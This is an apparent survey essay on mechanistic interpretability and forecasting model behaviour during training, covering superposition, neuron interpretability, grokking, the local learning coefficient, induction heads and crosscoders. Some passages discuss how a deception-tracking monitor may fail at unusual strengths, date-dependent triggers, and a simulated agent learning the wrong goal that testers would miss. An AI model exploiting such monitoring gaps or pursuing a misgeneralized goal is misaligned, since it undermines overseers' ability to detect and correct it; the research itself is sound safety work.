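The two-feature network also shows how superposition could cause failures. When p is small, the network is accurate on nearly every input but fails on the rare inputs that contain both features. Someone who had read its weights could identify those inputs in advance. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

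### Concepts that are not single directions

Some concepts take up more than one dimension. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cites work by Engels and colleagues that found language models representing the days of the week as a ring. On an evenly spaced ring, day number k sits at

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

so neighboring days are about 51 degrees apart, and counting three days forward is a rotation of about 154 degrees. A linear probe can still pick out Monday, because Monday's direction has a larger dot product with Monday's point than with any other day's. But a dictionary that lists seven separate day features leaves out their order, which matters for a question such as what day comes three days after Saturday.

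To break lines of text at a fixed width, a Claude model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the model represented this count as a position along a curve rather than as the length of a single vector. A sparse autoencoder can approximate such a curve with several entries, each active over one stretch of it. Someone who reads the entries one at a time may not notice that together they represent a single quantity.

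Linear tools can still read rings and curves fairly well. Hewitt's experiments challenge the hypothesis more directly. They test two ideas that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024: that adding two features' vectors combines the features, and that a longer vector means a stronger feature. Hewitt found a single steering vector that produces four different behaviors, one of them negative sentiment, depending only on how strongly one adds it. He also found two vectors that each steer toward their own task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

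One might object that a network would never produce these vectors by itself, since an optimizer found them. Hewitt anticipates this and sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural than an optimized vector. The objection still has some force, because the experiments don't show that networks store four concepts along one direction in ordinary use, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But a monitor also has to work on unusual inputs, and a direction that tracks deception at the strengths seen so far may represent something else at other strengths.

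### The case that neurons were clean all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are the right units after all. Cammarata works at the AI startup Goodfire and earlier, at OpenAI, helped develop techniques for studying individual neurons. The essay starts with the old evidence from InceptionV1. According to a Newsroom America article (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share.

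In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit that became another classic piece of evidence for superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing it there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is stored and read back this way.

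Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and an architecture that overloaded the later layers. Researchers have since improved such architectures to help deep layers learn. With those changes and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. That is a judgment, but readers can check it by browsing the neurons.

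Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, neurons in the small versions should have responded to mixtures of unrelated concepts. Instead, they responded to broader concepts. For example, a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence against superposition in these vision models, though it doesn't settle the question for language models.

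Language models had looked even worse. In 2023, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. A neuron that goes positive for one thing and negative for another has two poles, each with its own job.)

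These estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on how one counts weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a stricter rater might count it as representing several concepts. Cammarata describes the whole essay as a "working hypothesis."

Its main positive idea is "recursive generalization," which is meant to explain most of the neurons that still look polysemantic. During training, a neuron comes to detect new features that build on the ones it already detects. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy," then detected "diy," and later "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This combination would baffle someone who saw only the finished neuron and hadn't followed how each step in training led to the next.

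Under superposition, the concepts that share a neuron are close to arbitrary, so you can infer almost nothing about the others from knowing one. If recursive generalization is right, the concepts a neuron is known to respond to give some idea of what else it might respond to. That would be useful for forecasting, although explaining how a new response developed from earlier ones is much easier than predicting the next one.

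### Tests and replies

Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though the team grants that some are polysemantic.

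AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' behavior. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because most random passages have nothing to do with a given neuron's topic. Two other tests were harder. When the team disabled a neuron, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Text written from a description also activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions hold for at least some inputs outside that corpus.

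*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), tests whether the sparsity result holds in other models. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The group also notes that Goodfire left out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. These results mean that explaining a single prediction of a large model involves examining many neurons, but they do not show that individual neurons are hard to interpret. The group has not yet tested the 90% claim.

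Cammarata's view has some support from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two apparently unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

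Both sides could be partly right, because they have mostly studied different parts of the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which has more need for compression, but not in the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The toy model fits this division fairly well, because its compressed list h has no activation function of its own and is therefore more like the residual stream than a layer of neurons. However, Elhage and colleagues also built small examples of networks that compute with features in superposition.

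Other critics doubt that the essay brings anyone much closer to understanding a whole model. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to the same news article. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because naming what a neuron responds to is much easier than working out how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

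### Whether a complete list is possible

With a complete list of a model's features, a forecaster could check for a trigger that depends on the date, for example, and be reassured if the list had no such entry. According to Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, this would require every variable in the network's computation to be a direction and every direction to stand for one interpretable concept. A large enough list would then describe the model completely. But a network might compute entirely with directions and still have many that match no concept a person could name, so parts of even a complete list would be unreadable.

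If superposition is common, nobody knows how many concepts a network represents. The number of neurons doesn't determine the total, and the geometry allows for billions. Researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so the lack of a "deception" entry is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. The autoencoder's reconstruction error can show that the dictionary is missing something, but not what.

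If neurons are the right units, the list has the advantage of a known length, but it could still have important gaps. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2–4% lack an explanation, 40,000 to 80,000 poles are unexplained. An entry can also be incomplete. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that in rare cases responds to tornadoes, which an auditor who saw only its usual activations would have missed. A failure might depend on a rare response like this one, or on a combination of neurons that are each harmless alone. The small rise in average loss doesn't rule this out, because it could come from slightly worse predictions on every input or much worse predictions on a few.

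How well these results help forecast failures therefore depends heavily on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what was in Goodfire's dataset and proposes repeating the tests on stranger material, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also suggests judging any explanation of a model's behavior by whether it predicts that behavior better than a person could by just reading the prompt.

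## Small networks whose training can be followed in full

Researchers have worked out almost completely how a few networks solve the toy problems they were trained on, though nobody can explain a whole language model. They can go back through the saved checkpoints of these small networks and see when each part of the mechanism formed. If changes inside a network can ever be used to predict changes in its behavior, that should be easiest to do in these networks.

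### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

The best-known example is a network that adds numbers the way a clock adds hours. It receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained repeatedly on 30% of them. Each pass through the training pairs is an epoch.

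The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen, as if it had memorized the answers. Around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. In these experiments, networks generalized only with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, or another form of regularization.

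The finished network adds by rotating. Pick a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. Placing each number a at the angle wa arranges all 113 numbers around a circle, much as some language models arrange the days of the week. The network's first step turns a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. Its attention and feed-forward layers then combine these with two identities from school trigonometry:

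cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

For 100 + 50 with k = 14, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1° once whole turns are dropped. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. The identities give the sum a cosine of −0.86 and a sine of −0.50, which is the point at 210.3°. The number 37 is also at 210.3°, so its score is 1.

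But 45 sits only 3.2° from 37 on this circle and scores 0.998, so this frequency barely separates the two. The network therefore adds the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle for frequency 35, 45 is almost opposite 37 and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Nanda and colleagues found that simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency approximated 433 of the 512 neurons well. Replacing those neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed the network's performance, while removing everything else from the output cut the loss by 70%.

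The modular addition network has more than 200,000 weights, about 500 times as many as the AlgZoo network that ARC couldn't fully explain. ARC's standard was stricter, but size is evidently not the only obstacle to explaining a network. Modular addition has a neat solution that people could already describe mathematically, and the network happened to learn it.

The frequencies a network learns depend on its random starting weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks in which each neuron settles on one frequency. Each neuron starts with a small amount of every frequency. The one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest, until it dominates. They prove this for a simplified version of training. In principle, one could therefore forecast a neuron's final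 frequency before training begins. This is a much stronger kind of forecast than detecting an ability halfway through training, but it requires already knowing that frequencies are what to measure.

### Measuring progress that test scores miss

Once they understood the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues defined two measures that can be computed at any checkpoint. For restricted loss, they delete everything from the network's output except the five key frequencies, then measure the loss. This loss falls as the rotation mechanism starts to work. For excluded loss, they delete only the five key frequencies and measure the loss on the training pairs. Deleting those frequencies has little effect on a network that relies on memorized answers, so its excluded loss is low. The excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on rotation.

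The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network was building the mechanism that would solve the task, but the test loss showed no sign of it. The loss fell suddenly only later, when weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been outweighing the correct ones.

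The internal measures moved before test accuracy did, but they could not have been used to forecast the change, because both require the five key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. Another measure, of how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, can be computed without knowing which ones, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, when test performance was also improving. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to predict when the change will come.

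The measures are also tied to one task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes Fourier transforms, which split a signal into frequencies, as "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task." Even modular multiplication needs a different measure. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) tracks addition by how few frequencies dominate the weights, and multiplication by whether the weights favor sines or cosines.

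### From progress measures to forecasts

One alternative is to test whether the network's current activations already contain enough to solve the task, whatever the mechanism. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) did this with small networks trained to add modulo 31. At each checkpoint, they fitted a new linear readout to the activations, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the remaining pairs. Before training 20 networks, they chose which stretch of training to examine. Within that stretch, each network's training loss varied by less than 8% while its accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The new readout reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did.

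One can compute this without the finished network, so it could serve as an early warning. But all 20 networks went on to generalize, so even a warning given for every network would have been right each time. Estimating how often the warning is wrong requires including networks that never generalize.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) scores forecasts of grokking on 466 training runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on recognizing handwritten digits. It measures how early each alarm came and how often an alarm sounded for a run that never generalized. On the digit task, a forecaster that combined several internal signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalization. On new runs, with the predictions recorded beforehand, the median warning was 18,000 steps.

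That is a genuine forecast, but the same forecaster's warning time collapsed when Howe altered the training procedure in ways that shifted the timing of grokking. The alterations disrupted the extra signals that had kept false alarms down. A simpler probe still gave warnings, but it was more prone to false alarms. The best method combined that probe with a range of weight sizes within which earlier work had shown that grokking could occur. It kept 12,400 steps of warning under the altered procedures.

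On a set of algorithmic tasks, no forecaster kept false alarms at or below 5%. In some runs the right structure had formed but something blocked generalization, and these runs showed stronger signs of progress than runs that were about to succeed. Another probe seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, which looked like the best result in the paper until a confirmation test showed that the probe was mostly detecting Howe's alterations to training.

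### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

In grokking, the network can't yet do the task while the mechanism is forming. A network may also have an ability that no input tried so far has elicited. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, each with an input specifying color and size. They then tested the generators with inputs specifying small blue circles, which the training data didn't include.

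They plotted each model's progress in what they call concept space, with one axis for getting the color right and another for getting the size right. When asked for a small blue circle, a model at first drifted toward one of the combinations it had seen, such as a large blue circle. Later its path turned sharply toward the correct combination. Neither the loss nor the overall accuracy showed when this turn happened.

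Park and colleagues suspected that the models had learned at the turn to vary color and size independently. To test this, they steered the model's internal representation toward concepts such as blue. Separately, they exaggerated the request, for instance by asking for a bluer blue than they wanted. Both methods produced small blue circles from around step 6,000 in all five runs. With ordinary requests, some runs succeeded at around step 8,000 and others never did.

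Steering seems to have revealed the ability rather than supplied it, because two quite different methods both failed before the turn and began to work at about the same time. Park and colleagues also took the part of a finished model that processes requests and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this part swapped in, checkpoints from about the same point in training onward produced the right pictures. In the second phase, then, the model was mainly learning to connect requests to an ability it already had.

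The result also held for photographs of faces. A model whose training data included no women with hats failed to produce one on request within two million training steps, but did so when steered after about 500,000 steps.

For a safety tester, this means that a failed request is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The steering test measures what a model could do when steered. It would have raised false alarms as a forecast of how the model responds to normal requests, because some training runs never reached the point where those requests worked. The researchers also had to know which combination to try, and the pictures contained only a few simple concepts.

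### A measure of complexity

Unlike the measures so far, the local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a network's learned solution is without depending on knowledge of the task. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same behavior. In a neural network, for example, if a neuron's output weights are all zero, its input weights can take any value without changing the network's behavior.

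Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the measure by counting nearby solutions. Start from trained weights w* at a local minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε gets small, the volume shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. (The full formula sometimes has an extra logarithmic factor.)

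If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ = 1. With d weights in such a bowl, the volume is proportional to (√ε)^d, so λ = d/2. Statisticians call this a regular model, where every parameter matters. If the loss is instead w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the settings with a loss below ε form a cross, and λ = 1/4. When ε shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the disc's area also shrinks by 10,000, but the cross's area shrinks by only about 10. Specifying a good setting therefore takes much less precision with the second loss, even though both losses have two weights.

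Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead sample weight settings near w* and see how much worse they are on average:

λ̂ = (n / log n) · (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

The number of training examples is n. The sampler favors settings with low loss and has a term that pulls it back toward w*. Without that term, and with a loss of w², the samples follow a bell curve with an average loss of (log n) / (2n). Multiplying by n / log n gives the correct value, 1/2 per weight, or d/2 for d weights.

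The estimates closely matched the known values in linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, the only large networks for which theory gives these values. For ordinary networks, Lau and colleagues trust the estimates only for comparing similar models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) objects that the sampler needs many passes through the data to converge and that the pull toward w* is ad hoc.

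The LLC matters for forecasting because it affects which solution wins. In Bayesian learning, where one weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain the data, the probability of a region of solutions depends on its free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the loss at the best point in the region, and the region with the lowest F gets the most probability. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another's but an LLC 20 lower. Their F values are equal when n / log n = 20 / 0.01 = 2,000, at about 20,000 examples. The simpler solution is more probable until the data reaches that size, after which the more accurate one replaces it, often abruptly.

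*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) explains grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high local learning coefficient (LLC) to a general one with a lower LLC. If both solutions fit the training data equally well, training should favor the simpler one, which has the lower LLC. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC of small networks and found that estimates made from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalization. But because the amount of data is fixed during grokking, the theory can only predict which solution is preferred, not when training will reach it.

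In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested singular learning theory on toy networks and recovered some known scaling laws, but also found meaningful departures from the theory.

### A mouse that learns in stages

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the reward the agent earns. The theory suggested that training should move in jumps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, and that the LLC should rise at each jump.

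They tested this on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In 40% of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse typically learned in three stages. At first it moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed straight for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it went directly to the cheese. Across 25 trained agents, the average LLC was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

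The LLC rises as the mouse learns, whereas it falls in the grokking that Cullen and colleagues describe. The theory accounts for both changes, because the mouse gains reward by adopting a more complex policy, while the adding network already fits its training data and can only become simpler. A rise or fall in the LLC therefore doesn't by itself show whether a model is getting better or worse. In the mouse's training, the LLC rose during the jumps rather than before them. Elliott and colleagues identified the stages by comparing the mouse's policy with known strategies over all 14,520 possible positions of mouse and cheese.

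The second stage is a small example of the kind of failure that worries safety researchers. If training had stopped there, the agent would have learned the wrong goal, heading for the corner instead of the cheese, and a tester who always put the cheese in the corner would have seen perfect behavior. The tester couldn't have detected the problem from the LLC of 126 alone, because that number doesn't reveal that a better policy with an LLC of 329 exists. A tester who knew both policies could at least have used the LLC to tell which one the agent had.

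In the final stage, the LLC drifted downward in every run while the policy stayed about the same, so training was still reorganizing the network after the mouse had mastered the task. However, the theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely gradient descent resembles one.

### What carries over to large models

These networks show that a model can keep changing after its scores have stopped changing. Flat test results alone are therefore not enough to conclude that a large model is learning nothing new. We can't determine from toy networks how often large models make hidden progress of this kind.

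The long delay in grokking may be less common in large models. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test performance disappeared. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it repeated only a few times or not at all, which seems closer to having enough data than to making 10,000 passes through the same few thousand sums. However, training and test loss in Nanda's networks still dropped sharply partway through training, so abrupt learning doesn't depend on the delay.

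The clean mechanism is an even less safe guide to large models. The adding network had one task and one main circuit, and understanding it still took a lot of manual work. A large model has many circuits that may share components, and nobody can check an explanation of them against every possible input. Estimating the LLC doesn't require such an explanation, and researchers have begun to do it for small language models, but the LLC measures only a model's complexity, not what the model has learned.

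Howe lists what a developer would still need to forecast a dangerous ability. For most such abilities, nobody knows which internal structure forms first. A developer also usually trains its largest model only once, so it has no comparable runs in which the ability never appeared, which it would need to measure a monitor's false-alarm rate. Howe suggests creating such runs deliberately, by removing the training data that the ability depends on or by using an architecture that can't support it. If a monitor raises an alarm on those runs, it is responding to something other than the ability's development.

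## How internal structure forms while a language model trains

Researchers can't follow a language model's training in as much detail as a small network's, so they take the same measurement at many checkpoints and look for the point where it changes. The best-studied such change, the formation of induction heads, is big enough to see in the loss. Most other structure forms less visibly, so researchers have to know what to measure to find it.

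### Induction heads

An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head continues patterns that have already appeared. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

Induction takes two heads in different layers. A head sets its attention by comparing the current token with each earlier one, so it can't find "the token that came after 'Mrs'" by itself. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. The induction head then attends to a position whose record matches the current token.

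Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the amount by which a model predicts the 500th token of a text better than the 50th. Until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, the difference was less than 0.15 nats, meaning the extra context made the right token at most 1.2 times as likely. By 5 billion tokens, the difference was about 0.4 nats, or about 1.5 times as likely, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period. The loss curve also had a bump then, while everywhere else in training the loss fell at a steadily slowing rate.

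Induction heads may form just as in-context learning improves without causing the improvement, especially as nearly all the models saw the same text in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that a head could use the preceding token directly. With this change, one-layer models developed much more in-context learning than they normally do, and deeper models developed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers also eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The researchers did not run such ablations on the largest models, so the evidence for those models is mostly correlational.

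*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the causal account in a much simpler setting, where 19 numbers describe what the model has learned. Three of these numbers grew large during training, and together they form an induction head. A model in which only those three could change learned in much the same way, but slightly faster.

The name "induction head" doesn't fully describe what these heads do. In a replication published alongside the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced heads with idealized versions. A version that attended only to the previous token recovered 99% of what a previous-token head contributed, but one that followed a simple matching rule recovered only about 65% of what an induction head contributed. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also matched words with their translations.

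The induction heads also caused new errors. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one model got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys," which recurs, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter," because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs." Olsson and colleagues noticed this afterward, but someone who knew that induction heads were forming could have forecast mistakes on text that breaks its own pattern, even though the overall score was improving.

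### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Sparse autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce two unrelated lists of features. A crosscoder produces one list for all the checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, were the first to use crosscoders to study training. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations of successive checkpoints on the same piece of text, the crosscoder computes

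f = σ(W_enc,1 x₁ + W_enc,2 x₂ + … + b_enc)

x̂_t = W_dec,t f + b_dec,t

All the checkpoints share the list f, but each has its own decoder, so a feature can have a different direction at each checkpoint while keeping its place in the list. The training penalty grows with the length of each direction, so the crosscoder shrinks a feature's direction toward zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent. Plotting the length over training shows when the feature formed. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to detect features at individual checkpoints. The probes' errors were lower where the directions were longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

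Ge and colleagues applied the method to two models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, from Pythia, an open family with 154 public checkpoints per model. The researchers used 32 checkpoints from each model, including all 20 from before step 10,000.

Some features were already present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. The loss fell fastest during this period, when few of the later features existed, so a falling loss is a poor guide to when features form. Feature directions changed so much around step 1,000 that the earlier ones were nearly perpendicular to the later ones. A probe fitted before that point would probably have stopped working after it.

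Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Complex features tended to appear later, but the correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. In the larger model, previous-token features appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Pythia models train on about two million tokens per step, so most of these induction features appeared well after the period when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. The models differ, and a feature isn't the same as a head, but the sudden change they saw may be only the start of a longer process.

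Two other studies found that features change during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that features in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model went from detecting particular tokens to detecting whole grammatical groups, even after accuracy had leveled off. In *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025), Sawmya, Adler and Shavit trained sparse autoencoders on different checkpoints and model sizes, and found that features for particular subjects appeared at clear thresholds of training time and model size.

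To test whether the features matter to behavior, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are," where the verb must agree with a noun several words back. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's ability to choose the right verb. Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features for the phrase that separates the noun from its verb. Removing a few dozen of the top features destroyed this ability, while keeping only those features preserved it. Random features had far less effect. On a harder task, identifying who receives an object in a sentence with two names, removing the top features badly hurt performance, but keeping only those features wasn't enough to preserve it.

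This is good evidence that the model uses these features for these tasks, but it isn't a forecast, because the crosscoder needs activations from every checkpoint, including the last, and Ge and colleagues ranked the features by their average contribution across all of them. The method can also make changes look more abrupt than they are. Three features in the smaller model responded to long repeated passages, each appearing and vanishing abruptly during a different stretch of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept into even more features. The model had probably refined a single feature that the crosscoder represented as several.

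### Stages of complexity

Estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC), the measure of a solution's complexity from the previous section, requires only the weights and some data, whereas a crosscoder must first learn a large dictionary. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, then looked for what changed in each stage.

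| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which tokens follow which |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing significant found |

The stages match changes seen independently in other measurements, and similar stages appeared with other random starting weights. However, finding a plateau requires seeing the curve on both sides of it, so the method is better suited to dividing a finished run into stages than to warning of problems during training.

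An earlier sign of the induction circuit appeared between steps 900 and 6,500, when the heads that would later form it began to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream. No measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns revealed the circuit yet. But Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished model. With eight heads in each layer, there were 64 possible pairs. A forecaster without that knowledge would have had to watch all of them and find out how often a pair starts to connect without ever forming a circuit.

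They also trained a transformer on a simpler task, inferring a linear rule from a few examples. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the transformer kept getting better on typical inputs but worse on unusually large ones. The loss fell by only 0.12 over this period, while the LLC fell by about 56. Someone watching the LLC would have known that the network was changing substantially, but not that it was becoming fragile, because the language model's LLC also fell when its useful previous-token heads formed.

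Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured a separate LLC for each attention head by varying that head's weights while holding the rest of the model fixed. The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and then diverged, and heads with the same function had curves of similar shape. Heads that followed a simple rule, such as matching brackets, tended to have low LLCs, while those that memorized many phrases had high ones.

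The data can vary too. On ordinary text, the model's two induction heads finished with nearly identical values, but on computer code one had a much higher value than the other. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that the higher-value head had specialized in patterns common in code. To check, they removed each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions suffered most. The examples for the higher-value head contained more punctuation and special characters, which fit their hypothesis. This is a modest prediction about an existing model, but they made it before running the test. The estimates are uncertain, and Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

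### Choosing data to produce a structure

If data shape a model's internal structure, a developer could try to choose data that produce a particular structure. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this the dual of interpretability. Their method starts from susceptibilities, an idea that *Structural Inference* (2025) borrows from physics, where a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to an outside field. Here it measures how much some internal quantity, such as the LLC of a head, responds to a small change in the data:

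dμ = χ dh

The list dh contains the changes in how much weight training gives to each kind of data, dμ contains the resulting changes in the internal quantities, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. Suppose that one extra percentage point of code raises some quantity by 0.5. To raise it by 1, one would add two percentage points. With many quantities and many kinds of data, the calculation becomes

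dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, which picks the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired result.

Wang and Murfet tested this on the same three-million-parameter architecture. They used a trained model to identify the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, many of them in repeated phrases, and then trained new models with those tokens weighted at zero, one, two or four times the usual amount. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form when the weight was zero. At four times the usual weight, they formed sooner, and models often had three instead of the usual one or two.

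In a second experiment, models learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly formed. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The omitted strings show which rule it learned, since only the nesting rule rejects them. Of 100 models trained on the original data, most learned the counting rule, and the average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%.

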